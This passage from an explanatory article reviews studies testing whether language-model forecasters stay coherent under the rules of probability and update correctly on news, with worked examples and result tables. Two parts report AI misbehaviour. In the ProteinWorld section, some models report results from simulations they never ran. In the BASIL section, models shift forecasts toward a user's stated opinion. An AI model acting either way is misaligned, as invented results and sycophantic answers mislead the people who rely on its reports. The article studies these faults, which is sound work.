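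When Yuan and colleagues averaged ten independent runs per question, violations on the negation pairs and outcome sets together fell by 42%. Random variation therefore explains a good part of the problem, but most of it survived the averaging. (They had more success with a small model trained to reconcile the linked answers after reading the reasoning behind each one. It reduced the negation error by 89%.)

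A forecaster that misses negation by this much is unlikely to do well on the product rule, which requires three answers to be consistent. This can be tested directly, because Paleka and colleagues published their 2028 tuples. Running negation and the three conditional checks on all of them takes 300 × (2 + 3 + 4 + 4) = 3,900 questions per model. At the prices Potash paid for his 1,590 prompts, that would cost between a few dollars and about $170 per model, without web search. The test would first need to drop the tuples whose conditions have since been settled.

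### Recent models on the law of total probability

Tests of current models on conditional probabilities outside forecasting have had more encouraging results. In October 2026, Potash tested seven current models on the law of total probability, using his questions about records in the prompt. Each question has an unknown, such as whether a news source is careful.

For each claim, he measured the gap in log-odds between a model's direct answer and the weighted average of its answers for each state of the unknown. The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)). Near 50%, a gap of 0.1 in log-odds is about 2.5 percentage points. The table shows the average gap over 90 items and how many of the 130 comparisons had a gap above 0.5. There are more comparisons than items because some items allow two.

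| Model | Average gap (log-odds) | Gaps above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 2 (2%) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 4 (3%) |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 16 (12%) |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 20 (15%) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 25 (19%) |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 26 (20%) |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 32 (25%) |

The last column can serve as a rough failure rate because a gap of 0.5 in log-odds is close to the benchmark's tolerance, an arbitrage score of 0.01. Such a gap scores about 0.016 for probabilities near 0.5 and about 0.006 for probabilities near 0.1. By this measure, the best current models fail the total probability check on 2% or 3% of comparisons, while GPT-4o failed on 35%.

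Much of that improvement could come from the easier task. When an item from an artificial setting gave every number, each model was nearly exact because it only had to calculate. The gaps grew when the evidence was verbal ("most sources are careful") and the claim combined several linked statements, with the average gap reaching 0.64 for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 0.80 for Claude Haiku 5.5. Forecasting questions also give no numbers, and their evidence is even vaguer, so the same models would probably fail more often on future events.

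Potash also asked some of the questions in three wordings, to separate unstable answers from inconsistent ones. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash have the same average gap, but as the wording changed, GLM's gaps mostly scattered around zero, while many of Gemini's stayed on one side of zero. A tester could reduce GLM's gap by averaging repeated answers, but that wouldn't help much with Gemini, whose judgments actually conflict.

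Longer reasoning didn't make the models more coherent. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 used about 400 to 500 tokens (word fragments) of reasoning per answer, while the less coherent Grok, Gemini and GLM used 4,400 to 7,200. Some reasoning seems necessary, though. *From Prompts to Posteriors* found that models answering without reasoning neither kept their probabilities consistent nor reliably calculated simple Bayesian updates. In the same study, modern reasoning models mostly obeyed the basic rules, but they gave all their answers in one conversation, where they could see their earlier numbers and make later ones fit.

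In Potash's data, larger gaps also went with larger errors against the true probability within every model, with correlations from 0.40 to 0.62. Part of this relationship is automatic, because two numbers that are far apart can't both be near the truth. Still, the size of the gap can help a user spot a forecaster's less reliable answers, while the correlations with the Brier score only compare whole forecasters.

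In *Partition, Prompt, Aggregate*, Wolf, Kleine Buening and colleagues (2026) applied the same rule to populations. They split a population in two, then kept splitting the parts to form a tree of ever narrower groups. At each level, they described the groups in words, prompted the model for an estimate for each, and added up the estimates weighted by group size. A consistent model should give the same total at every level. They found widespread violations in frontier models across several subject areas.

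Suppose 40% of a country's adults live in cities, and a model estimates that 60% of city dwellers and 30% of everyone else support a ban on wood stoves. The implied national figure is 0.40 × 0.60 + 0.60 × 0.30 = 0.42. If the model answers 0.55 for the whole country, it has broken the law of total probability.

Wolf and colleagues use the same arithmetic as the total-probability check, but they ask for shares of people, whereas a forecaster gives the probability of an event that will happen once or not at all. The number of people who live in a city can be looked up, but a condition such as "the minister leaves" may never be met, and the forecaster has to supply its probability as well. Population estimates also avoid the problems with deadlines, void questions and causal readings that complicate conditional forecasts. A model could therefore pass one kind of test and fail the other, so the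 violations that Wolf and colleagues found are weak evidence about how often frontier models would break the rules when forecasting events.

A big advantage of their test is that survey data can show which answer is wrong. When the model answered as people from particular groups would, the total built from narrow groups often matched the human data better than the direct estimate did. They call this the macro fallacy, meaning that the model has information about the parts but doesn't use it when asked about the whole. Potash's results are evidence against always replacing a forecaster's unconditional answer with the average of its conditional ones. On the items where Gemini 3.8 Flash was most inconsistent, the weighted average was closer to the truth 64% of the time, but for Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro the direct answer had the smaller average error.

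## Testing updates on news placed in the prompt

Most people who use a forecaster show it a news story and ask the question again, rather than asking it to suppose something. A tester can do the same by putting a report in the prompt and measuring how far the forecast moves. The forecaster's answers to three other questions determine how far the forecast should move.

### The procedure

In the bank example from the section on wording, the bank had a 30% chance of failing this year (H). Suppose the news is a report that its finance chief has resigned. The tester asks four questions, each in a separate session:

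- The prior: how probable is it that the bank will fail this year? The forecaster answers 0.30.
- The news if H is true: suppose that the bank will fail this year. How probable is it that newspapers will report by the end of April that its finance chief has resigned? It answers 0.50.
- The news if H is false: the same question, supposing that the bank survives. It answers 0.10.
- The updated forecast: with the report in the prompt, how probable is it that the bank will fail this year? It answers 0.45.

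Bayes' theorem is easiest to apply in log-odds, where it becomes an addition:

log-odds of H after the news = log-odds of H before the news + ln[ P(news|H) / P(news|not H) ]

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the news favours H. Here it is 5, so the log-odds should rise by ln 5 = 1.61, from ln(0.30/0.70) = −0.85 to 0.76, which is a probability of 0.68. The forecaster answered 0.45, which has log-odds of −0.20, so its log-odds rose by only 0.65, about 40% of the required update.

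The advantage of measuring updates in log-odds is that the required update doesn't depend on the prior. In percentage points, the same report should raise a forecast of 0.50 by 33 points but a forecast of 0.90 by only 8.

The two middle questions ask about the report rather than the resignation because the press may be more likely to cover a resignation at a failing bank than at a healthy one. They ask about any report of the resignation because the probability of an article with one exact wording is practically zero. If the forecaster's 0.10 could have been rounded from anything between 0.075 and 0.125, the required forecast could be anything from 0.63 to 0.74.

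The news should also be new to the model. If the story was in its training data, its prior already reflects the news, and the correct update is zero. An invented story avoids this problem, but a model may treat it as unreliable and reasonably update less. Real stories published after the training data ends are the best choice.

A forecast can also change without any news. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, describes a forecasting agent that searches the web in steps and revises its probability after each one. One question was whether the website WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" by July 2025. In one run the forecast fell from 0.50 to 0.05 after the first search, and rose to 0.65 when the agent found that the president had signed an order and Google Maps had changed its label. After several inconclusive searches it dropped to 0.28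 at the final step. That last change followed no new finding. The model had put together two things it had already come across, which suggested that the site's maps were static images that someone has to edit by hand. (The outcome was no.)

Reconsidering in this way often improves the forecast, but a tester who sees only the forecasts before and after the news would mistake the change for a response to the news. To check, she can ask the prior question several times and note how much the answers vary, then do the same with an irrelevant story in the prompt. If the irrelevant story moves the forecast as much as the resignation does, the test has measured something other than updating.

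With many items, a tester can plot each observed update against the one Bayes' theorem requires and fit a line. A slope of 1 means the updates are the right size on average, a slope below 1 means they are too small, and a slope above 1 means they are too large.

### Small updates in the right direction

In *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025) ran a version of this test on pre-trained models, which have learned only to continue text and have not been further trained as assistants. These models don't reliably answer questions, so the researchers used the probabilities the models assigned to pieces of text.

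One of the researchers' ten categories is novelists, where the prompt opens with a remark about literary styles. The prior is the probability the model gives to "Jane Austen" as the continuation of "My favourite author is". The evidence is a sentence such as "I prefer reading social observers", and the updated probability is that of "Jane Austen" when this sentence comes first. For the likelihood, the researchers reversed the order and measured how probable the evidence sentence is after the speaker has named Austen. Each number came from a separate instance of the model.

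Imran and colleagues compared two candidates at a time, such as Austen and Shakespeare, because nobody can list every possible favourite author. GPT-4o generated the candidates, the evidence and the opening remarks, which gave 6,460 test cases. The researchers then calculated the correlation between the required and observed updates, which they call the Bayesian Coherence Coefficient. The table shows the larger of the two models they list for each family.

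| Model family | Parameters (billions) | Correlation | Slope | Updates in the right direction | Slope ÷ correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 1.6 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 68% | 0.55 |
| Pythia | 12.0 | 0.68 | 0.40 | 74% | 0.58 |
| Falcon 3 | 10.3 | 0.69 | 0.35 | 74% | 0.51 |
| Llama 3 | 8.0 | 0.74 | 0.46 | 75% | 0.62 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 14.8 | 0.74 | 0.48 | 76% | 0.65 |

Larger models had higher Bayesian Coherence Coefficients. Across all the models tested, the coefficient had a correlation of 0.906 with the logarithm of the number of parameters, and within each family it rose with size, except for one pair of GPT-2 models. It also rose with scores on all six general benchmarks, though the trend was significant for only four.

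The slope was below 1 in every model, ranging from 0.30 to 0.48 in the ten models the paper lists. The correlation can still be high because it ignores scale. If a forecaster always moved its log odds exactly 40% as far as it should, its correlation would be a perfect 1 and its slope 0.4. Starting at 0.50, it would respond to news that justifies 0.90 by answering 0.71.

The slope may overstate how small the updates were, though. The slope of an ordinary least-squares line equals the correlation times the ratio of the observed updates' spread to the required updates' spread. The last column divides the slope by the correlation to recover that ratio, and it suggests that the observed updates were spread about 50% to 65% as widely as the required ones. The rest of the slope's shortfall from 1 comes from scatter. Some of that scatter is probably noise in the required updates, because the probability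 of a sentence depends on its phrasing as well as its meaning, and noise in the horizontal variable flattens a fitted line. Imran and colleagues found smaller slopes when the evidence sentences were less probable. They suspect that the updates are small partly because the evidence is improbable relative to the candidates' names, but they leave the cause open.

### Correlation or error

Imran and colleagues use these results to dispute the finding by Fluri and colleagues that GPT-4 was no better than GPT-3.5-turbo on Bayes' rule. One explanation for that finding is the reversal curse, the tendency of models that learn "A is B" in training to fail on "B is A". Imran and colleagues argue that if the curse were the cause, it should have hurt their own results too. They suggest that the finding instead comes from measuring the size of the error, which can penalize a model for being more confident.

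The error score can make a model look better than it is. In an extreme case, if a model gives every word in its vocabulary the same probability, the required and observed updates are both zero, so the error is zero and the model looks perfectly Bayesian. Raising the temperature, which flattens a model's probabilities, also distorted the error score more than it distorted the correlation.

This is a good objection to relying on an error score alone, but a correlation doesn't measure whether the updates are the right size. A forecaster that moved a hundredth as far as it should could have a correlation of 1 and still be useless to anyone who wanted to act on the news. A tester should report the correlation, the slope and the average error together, because no single one of them detects every fault.

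The objection is only a hypothesis about the cause of GPT-4's result. Fluri and colleagues asked assistant models to state probabilities for future events, while Imran and colleagues measured the probabilities that pre-trained models of up to about 15 billion parameters assigned to text. The two studies used different models, questions and ways of getting probabilities, so both findings could be right.

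### When the required update is wrong

The procedure assumes that the forecaster's likelihoods are reliable. Suppose they make a report five times as probable at a failing bank as at a sound one, when the true ratio is nearer two. An update 40% of the size those likelihoods require would then be about right. The test would correctly detect incoherence, but the error would be in the likelihoods.

Murphy's work gives some reason to suspect this. He replayed his agent's searches on 80 forecasting questions and replaced the model's own revisions with updates calculated using Bayes' theorem. For each batch of search results, Google's Gemini 3 Flash rated from 0 to 10 how typical the results would be if the event were going to happen and, in a separate call, if it weren't. He added 0.5 to both ratings and used the logarithm of their ratio as the weight of the evidence. For instance, ratings of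 8 and 3 give a weight of ln(8.5/3.5) = 0.89. He then added the weights to the log-odds of the starting forecast.

The calculation worked best with the weights multiplied by 0.35. Several versions did best with even smaller weights, and one did best with the evidence ignored. The best version scored 65.7 on the Brier Index, where 100 is perfect and always answering 0.5 scores 50. That was better than the starting forecasts (63.1) but worse than the agent's own revisions (70.4). When Murphy asked the model for the log of the ratio in a single call, the answers were inflated and often had the wrong sign.

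The resemblance between Murphy's 0.35 and the slopes of 0.30 to 0.48 in pre-trained models may well be a coincidence, rather than a sign that models exaggerate likelihoods by a constant factor and then discount them correctly. Murphy's agent read up to ten batches of results, many of which probably repeated the same facts, and adding up their weights counts those facts several times, whereas Imran and colleagues used one sentence of evidence at a time. Murphy also chose the best weight on the same 80 questions he used to score it, so the exact value means little. But his result is a decent reason not to treat the Bayesian answer as the better forecast. The test shows that four answers are inconsistent, and finding which is at fault requires examining all four.

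### Human forecasters as the standard

A tester who distrusts the likelihoods can compare the model with people instead. Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2026) built a benchmark for this, EvolveCast, in *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* They took 203 yes/no questions from Metaculus, each with at least 100 human forecasts, and treated a new comment on a question as a sign that something had happened. For each comment, they searched the previous week's news and kept the headline and title of the article closest in meaning to the comment. This gave 1,613 question-news pairs.

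Each model forecast the question as of the day the question opened, then again as of the day of the news, with the news item in the prompt. It answered on a scale from 1 ("extremely unlikely") to 10 ("almost certain"). The researchers compared the change in the model's forecast with the change in the Metaculus crowd's forecast over the same period, and counted them as agreeing when both rose, both fell or both stayed the same.

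They tested three small models that DeepSeek had trained to imitate its R1 reasoning model, with 1.5, 7 and 8 billion parameters, and three ordinary models of matching sizes. The reasoning models matched the direction of the crowd's change 25%, 35% and 34% of the time, and the ordinary ones between 22% and 26%. Guessing at random among the three options would match it a third of the time. The models' changes typically differed from the crowd's by 15 or 16 percentage points, and every model was further from the crowd after seeing the news than before.

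The 8-billion-parameter reasoning model did better, at 49%, when asked whether the news should move the forecast up, down or not at all, so the news items contained a usable signal that the numerical forecasts did not capture. Here the two larger reasoning models heavily favoured "still" (no change), while the smallest often answered "up" whatever the crowd had done. Giving the models all the news since the question opened, rather than only the latest item, made the two larger ones worse.

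Yuan, Ding and Vlachos conclude that the models update too conservatively. The models' preference for "still" supports this, but the main scores can't, because a squared difference is the same whether a model moves too little or too much. Dividing the models' average movement by the crowd's average movement would have settled the question. Their explanation, that the large amount of training data outweighs a short item in the prompt, is plausible but untested.

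The human standard has a clear attraction. Metaculus forecasts have a good record, the news is real, and the tester doesn't need to ask for a single likelihood. But much is lost:

- The crowd reacted to everything that happened between the two dates, in full articles and in discussion with each other, while the model saw a headline and a title. A model with less evidence should usually move less.
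- The model and the crowd start from different priors. With the same evidence, a forecaster at 0.50 and one at 0.90 should move by different numbers of percentage points, so a difference between them is no proof that either broke Bayes' theorem.
- The crowd can be slow or wrong, and a model that was right to disagree with it loses marks.

EvolveCast also rescales the human forecasts. A crowd forecast of 1 becomes 0.73, and a rise from 0.55 to 0.70 counts as about 8 points instead of 15. Above a probability of about one third, this shrinks the human changes, so models could be underreacting even more than the comparison suggests. The paper also describes applying the formula to the probability that the crowd gave to the *correct* outcome. If the code does this, a crowd that lowered its forecast on a question that resolved to no would count as having moved up. That alone could make agreement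 between the models and the crowd close to chance, so anyone reusing the benchmark should check the code.

The researchers preferred the crowd to the final outcome as a benchmark because, they said, a model that guessed 100% early on would score well if the event happened. That can happen on a single question, but over many questions this overconfidence worsens the model's average score. If events of some kind happen 60% of the time, always answering 100% gives an average Brier score of 0.40, which is worse than the 0.24 from always answering 60%. The main problem with using outcomes is that detecting a small error in updating takes a great many questions.

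### An exact standard, with the prior in the prompt

A third option is to invent a world in which the right answer can be calculated. *From Prompts to Posteriors* does this with ProteinWorld, where a program invents eight protein classes, six experiments and the probabilities that link them. The prompt gives the model all of this, along with a prior for each class, and the model must estimate the probability of each class after each experimental result. A separate program calculates the exact answer.

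The better models that answered without reasoning often identified the most likely class but gave it too much or too little probability. When they used their own probabilities to choose the next experiment, they were at least 30% less successful than a perfect Bayesian. With reasoning, current open models came very close to the exact answers, and Google's Gemma 4 31B matched the perfect Bayesian throughout. The remaining errors were mostly arithmetic mistakes.

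A harder version of ProteinWorld has no formula for the answer, so it requires a simulation. Models identified the need for one, but without a way to run code they sometimes reported results from simulations they had not run. With access to Python, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote and ran a proper simulation and again matched the perfect Bayesian.

Another test used Twenty Questions, where the likelihoods come from the models' own judgments about which animals fit each answer. This is closer to updating on news, because no one states how strong the evidence is. Reasoning also helped a great deal here, but only Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent for as many as ten questions.

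So when a current reasoning model fails a news test, the cause is probably not an inability to apply Bayes' theorem. The news test also requires the model to recall its own prior, judge how much a story matters and realize that the theorem applies, none of which ProteinWorld requires.

Seeing its earlier answers is enough to make a model's forecasts much more consistent. In the same study, three models answered questions about linked future events, such as whether a film's score would pass different thresholds, and their answers were checked against the basic rules of probability. When each question had its own conversation, more than half of the sets of answers broke the rule being tested, for almost every combination of model and rule. When the questions shared a single conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro broke a rule in 10% of cases and Gemma 4 31B in one case out of 30.

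### Forecasters that drop the prior

A forecaster can update too much by answering from the evidence alone and ignoring how probable the event was beforehand. Psychologists call this base-rate neglect when people do it, and they have also documented the opposite error, conservatism, in which people update too little.

*AUTODISCOVERY* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) had GPT-4o propose hypotheses about a dataset, test them with code and look for results that changed its verdict. To measure the change, the system asked the model many times whether a hypothesis was true, first without the results and then with them. It estimated the model's initial belief from the first set of answers and its updated belief from both sets combined. Each estimate also included one imaginary "true" and one imaginary "false". If the model says "true" 8 times out of 10 before seeing the results and once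 out of 10 afterwards, the estimate falls from (1 + 8)/12 = 0.75 to (1 + 8 + 1)/22 = 0.45.

Adding the counts is right if the model's later answers reflect only the results. If those answers already include its prior, the formula counts the prior twice, and the model's belief has actually fallen to about 0.10. Adding the counts also gives the prior as much weight as the experiment, however decisive it was.

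A tester can tell which applies by giving the same news to forecasters with different priors, for instance by stating a different base rate in each prompt. In the table, the news has a likelihood ratio of 5. One forecaster ignores its prior, and the other keeps it but makes 40% of the required update.

| Prior | Correct forecast | Forecaster that drops the prior | Forecaster that updates by 40% |
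|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.83 | 0.09 |
| 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.94 |

The forecaster that drops its prior updates far too much when the event was improbable, is exactly right when the prior is 0.50, and moves in the wrong direction when the event was already likely. A test that only uses priors near 0.50 would miss these errors, and one that averages over many priors might report updates of about the right size. The conservative forecaster's updates are too small by the same proportion in every row.

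### Updates driven by the user's opinion

A prompt often includes someone's opinion about the news along with the news. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) measures how much such opinions move a forecast to study sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with their users. An opinion can be evidence, so a model that responds to one isn't necessarily being sycophantic. To separate sycophancy from a response to evidence, the paper compares three prompts. One gives only the evidence, one adds that a named third person believes the outcome will occur, and one adds that the user believes it ("I believe").

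The researchers tested six models on predicting how a conversation would end, judging whether an action was moral and judging whether a culture would accept it. As in the procedure above, they asked each model for its prior, the two likelihoods and its updated probability. When the prompt contained no opinion, the updated probability typically missed the answer Bayes' theorem gives from the model's own prior and likelihoods by 0.20 for GPT-4o-mini, the best model, and by 0.45 for Mistral 7B, the worst. These errors are large, and model size did not predict them well, since the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 did about as well as Claude Haiku 4.5.

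The next table shows how far the opinions then moved the forecasts, in log-odds.

| Model | Third person's opinion | Extra effect when the opinion is the user's |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.04 | 1.16 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.08 | 0.62 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

Starting from 0.50, an increase of 1.16 in log-odds would take a forecast to 0.76, while an increase of 0.07 would take it to 0.52. The smallest models changed their forecasts in response to the user's opinion but not anyone else's. GPT-4o-mini changed its forecasts in response to any opinion, almost regardless of whose it was. The largest figure is partly an artefact of taking one answer per question, because it fell to 0.35 when the researchers took five.

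The comparison assumes that "I" and a stranger with a common first name are equally well informed, but a user asking about their own negotiation may know more than the stranger. The error scores also compare every answer with the Bayesian result for the evidence alone, so a model that sensibly learned from an informed opinion would score worse.

Atwell and colleagues also split the cases by whether the model had overshot or undershot before it saw the user's opinion. The user's agreement increased GPT-4o-mini's error by 0.10 when the model had overshot and reduced it by 0.10 when the model had undershot. Over all cases the two effects nearly cancelled, and the average change was −0.01. This is mostly arithmetic, since a push in one direction corrects an undershoot and worsens an overshoot. A conservative forecaster can therefore look better calibrated because its user is pushing it, and will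 look worse when the user pushes the other way.

A tester should therefore remove opinions, including quotations from analysts, from the news she uses, or at least run the neutral version as well. She should also ask for the probability directly. When Atwell and colleagues instead asked models how many times out of ten they would call the outcome true, the average error rose from about 0.31 to 0.43.

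### Why studies find both too little and too much updating

The small slopes may reflect the type of model tested, since they come from pre-trained models, which have not been trained to answer questions or reason about evidence. In EvolveCast, reasoning training raised a 7-billion-parameter model's agreement with the crowd from 26% to 35%. In ProteinWorld, turning on reasoning removed most of the error. Figures from pre-trained models may therefore not apply to assistant models, though neither result shows that assistant models overreact.

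How the tester gets the number could matter as much. EvolveCast compared stated confidence with a score based on token probabilities and found little difference. But that score was the average probability of the words in the model's answer, so it would hardly change if a model switched from a confident "yes" to a confident "no". Imran and colleagues measured a different quantity, and the EvolveCast comparison doesn't show whether text probabilities and stated probabilities respond to news in the same way. Measuring both on one model with the same news would show this.

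The same forecaster can overreact to weak news and underreact to strong news. Suppose it answers in steps of ten points and never goes above 0.90. News with a likelihood ratio of 1.2 should move it from 0.50 to 0.55, so if it answers 0.60, its update is more than twice as large as it should be in log-odds. News with a ratio of 100 should move it from 0.50 to 0.99, so if it answers 0.90, it makes less than half the required update. This forecaster would appear to overreact in a study that used mostly weak news and to underreact in one that used strong news. A single slope fitted to all the news would hide the overreaction, because strong items have the most influence on the fitted line.

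Whether the model can see its prior also matters, though the evidence on this is thinner. A model that sees its earlier forecast can adjust it, but in a fresh session it has to make a new forecast with a striking news story in the prompt, and one would expect it to neglect the base rate then. The gap between single and separate conversations suggests this, but those tests used linked questions without news. When Yuan, Ding and Vlachos put the human crowd's forecast in the prompt, the models' updates didn't measurably improve, but that forecast wasn't the models' own prior, and the models were small.

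A tester can separate these explanations with 80 updated forecasts, not counting repeats. She takes twenty news items, half weak and half strong, and writes two versions of each question, one with a low base rate and one with a high one. She then runs every version with and without the model's own prior in the prompt. If the slope is below 1 only for strong news, the forecaster is probably avoiding extreme answers. If the two base rates lead to the same forecast, the forecaster is ignoring its prior. If showing the prior fixes that, users can include it in their own prompts.

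## Why the product rule fails more often than negation, and when it does not

On the arbitrage score, language models usually break the product rule more often than the negation rule, and they usually break the total-probability rule less often. OpenAI's o1-mini was an exception on questions from forecasting sites, where it broke the product rule less often than the negation rule.

The product rule combines three answers and negation only two, but the extra opportunity for random error does not explain why the product rule usually fails more often if the error is of the kind that Paleka and colleagues assume in their scoring.

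### What random error predicts

The benchmark's tolerance, an arbitrage score of 0.01, allows a gap of about 0.2 × √(c(1 − c)) between the product and the joint forecast c. That gap is 0.10 when c is 0.50 but only 0.034 when c is 0.03. The same formula applies to a negation pair, with the probability of the event in place of c.

Suppose a forecaster is coherent on average, but each answer has an independent random error with variance s²p(1 − p), where p is the average answer and s sets the amount of noise. Paleka and colleagues build their noise-based score on errors of this form. They don't use it to compare the checks, but the comparison takes only a few lines. Both answers in a negation pair have the same variance, so the variance of the gap is

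2s²p(1 − p)

For the product rule, with a for F(E), b for F(H|E) and c = ab, the variance of the gap is

s²[b²a(1 − a) + a²b(1 − b) + c(1 − c)] = s²[2c(1 − c) − c(1 − a)(1 − b)]

The last term can only reduce the total, so the variance is at most 2s²c(1 − c), the same as for a negation pair about an event with probability c. The third answer does not make the check harder, because multiplying a and b shrinks their errors.

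With noise of s = 0.1, about 16% of negation pairs fail, compared with 12% of product-rule tuples whose average answers are 0.30, 0.60 and 0.18. With enough noise to make half the negation pairs fail, 46% of those tuples fail. GPT-4o failed about half its negation pairs but 66% of its product-rule tuples, so noise of this form can't explain why it failed the product rule more often.

Random error alone would produce something close to o1-mini's exception. On forecasting-site questions, o1-mini failed 58% of negation pairs. Noise that produces this rate should make the product rule fail between about 45% of the time, if E and H given E are both very unlikely, and 54%, if they have the probabilities above. The actual rate was 41%, which is within the margin of error of the lower figure. The usual order, in which the product rule fails more often than negation, is therefore what needs explaining.

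The same algebra applies to total probability. The variance of its gap is also at most that of negation, and usually less, because averaging two conditional forecasts cancels some of their error. In the minister example, noise with s = 0.1 makes 12% of total-probability tuples fail. This is one reason models do better on total probability than on negation under the arbitrage score. The noise-based score removes this advantage because it divides each gap by the noise expected in it, so noise of this form would make every check fail equally often.

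Errors might instead be the same size at every probability. The table shows roughly how often each check fails if every answer has a standard deviation of 0.05 and P(E) equals P(H | E).

| Probability of E, and of H given E | Negation failures | Product-rule failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 20% | 16% |
| 0.50 | 16% | 16% |
| 0.30 | 20% | 29% |
| 0.20 | 26% | 45% |

With this kind of error, the product rule is harder to satisfy for unlikely events, because the joint probability is smaller still and the allowance shrinks with it. That could be why o1-mini failed the product rule and the three-step check much more often on news questions than on forecasting-site ones, but failed negation and total probability slightly less often, if the news questions were about less likely events. Paleka and colleagues don't report how likely the events were, but they released the forecasts, so anyone could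 sort the tuples by the size of the product and see whether failures are more common when it is small.

Rounding adds an error of roughly constant size, and it has almost no effect on the negation rule. A model that answers in steps of ten points rounds 0.26 and 0.74 to 0.30 and 0.70, which still add up to 1. Rounding can break the product rule, because the product of two rounded probabilities need not equal the rounded joint probability.

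### Errors that lean one way

A forecaster with a systematic error usually misses in the same direction, and the published figures suggest that GPT-4o-mini did so on the product rule.

Comparing a model's average score with its failure rate helps show whether its errors are systematic. The arbitrage score is roughly the squared gap divided by 4c(1 − c). If the gaps followed a bell curve centred on zero, an average score of 0.062 would put at most about 69% of tuples over the tolerance, even if some questions were much noisier than others. GPT-4o-mini had that average on the product rule for news questions, but it failed 88% of tuples. It must have missed by a moderate amount on nearly every tuple, which suggests a systematic error. On negation, its average of 0.036 would allow a failure rate of up to 60%, but it failed only 43%, so most pairs were nearly right and a few were badly wrong.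 For o1-mini on news questions, the product-rule average of 0.07 would allow up to 71%, and it failed 66%, so random scatter is enough to explain its failures.

Models may systematically set joint forecasts too high. Psychologists have studied an extreme version of this error in people, the conjunction fallacy, since Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described it in 1983. People who commit it judge two events together to be more probable than one of them alone.

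Recent language models seldom commit the fallacy outright. *OptimismBench* (Cho and Koshiyama, 2026) tested five models for it on 50 items, and their failure rates ranged from 0% to 10%. It also tested three of the models on the same items in ten languages. Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed 0.5% of the time and Claude Haiku 4.5 failed 8.5%, and the rates varied little across languages.

Low error rates on familiar puzzles may overstate a model's skill, though. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) asked a model called Jev which was more probable, that a person had a certain occupation or that the person had the occupation and also belonged to an activist group. Jev answered correctly in all 500 trials with the original wording and incorrectly in all 500 with an edited version. The original closely resembles Tversky and Kahneman's much-reprinted puzzle, so Jev may have learned the answer. The test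 covered only one model and one puzzle, and Jev had to choose between statements rather than forecast each, but the result is still a good reason to write new items.

A forecaster can also avoid the conjunction fallacy and still give a joint forecast that is much too high. In the minister example, the joint forecast of 0.28 is below both single forecasts but well above the product, 0.18. Only 20% of GPT-4o-mini's joint forecasts fell outside the range that its single forecasts allow, so most of its product-rule failures must be of this milder kind.

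Another possible systematic error is that models ignore conditions. Cho and Koshiyama's results count against the simplest form of this error, in which a condition has no effect on the forecast. When they added one sentence of favourable or unfavourable background to a scenario, the two versions of GPT-5.4's forecast differed by 20.5 points, and those of Claude Sonnet 4.6 by 25.8. But forecasts did not always change in the right direction. In a test where the probability should have risen or fallen step by step as evidence accumulated, the five models broke the order in 27% to 47% of cases. This rate isn't directly comparable with the conjunction rate, because a case with four stages gives a model three chances to break the order. If each change went the wrong way 15% of the time, 39% of cases would contain a mistake. Both tests also state the evidence as fact, and a model might treat a supposition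 differently.

A tester can tell the two errors apart by the sign of ab − c, but only if some of her question pairs have an E that makes H less likely. For the minister's departure and the early election, the coherent forecasts are 0.30 for the departure, 0.60 for the election if the minister leaves, and 0.18 for both, while the unconditional forecast for the election is 0.32. In a second pair, the departure makes the government less likely to pass its budget by December. The chance of passing it is 60% overall but 40% if the minister leaves, so the joint probability is 0.12.

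| Error | ab − c for the election | ab − c for the budget |
|---|---|---|
| Joint forecast half as high again as it should be | −0.09 | −0.06 |
| Condition ignored | −0.08 | +0.06 |
| Forecast moves twice as far as it should on the condition | +0.08 | −0.06 |

When E makes H more likely, inflating the joint forecast and ignoring the condition both give a negative sign. The budget pair distinguishes these two errors. A model that answers the conditional question as if it were the joint one also gives a negative sign on both pairs, but its conditional and joint forecasts will be nearly equal.

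### Hedging towards one half

A third systematic error, pulling every answer towards 0.5, fits the published figures better than either of these. Suppose a cautious forecaster moves each coherent answer halfway to 0.5, so that 0.30 becomes 0.40 and 0.60 becomes 0.55. The joint forecast rises from 0.18 to 0.34, but the product of the other two is 0.22, so the tuple fails with an arbitrage score of 0.018.

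The same forecaster passes the negation check exactly. If it moves 0.32 up to 0.41, it moves 0.68 down to 0.59, and the two still sum to 1. It also passes the total probability check, with a gap of 0.02. Moving estimates toward 0.5 is therefore enough to produce the usual order of the three checks.

This explanation also predicts the results on the rest of the benchmark. Hedging of this kind can break only three of the ten checks: the product rule, the three-step check and the "but" check on "at least one" of two events. On news questions, GPT-4o-mini failed these three most often, at 88%, 85% and 75%, and failed no other check more than 43% of the time. On the 2028 questions, GPT-4o also failed these three most often, at 66%, 65% and 58%, and failed no other check more than 49% of the time.

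Inflated joint forecasts would also break these three checks, but they would break the "and-or" check too, because it adds the forecast for "both" to the forecast for "at least one". Hedging usually raises the first forecast and lowers the second, so the errors cancel. GPT-4o-mini failed "and-or" 38% of the time and GPT-4o 46%, each slightly less often than it failed negation. This favours hedging as the explanation, although two closely related models are a small sample and nobody seems to have tested the idea directly. An easy test would be to check whether a model's joint forecasts are too high mainly when the product is small and about right when it is near 0.5, as they should be if the model hedges.

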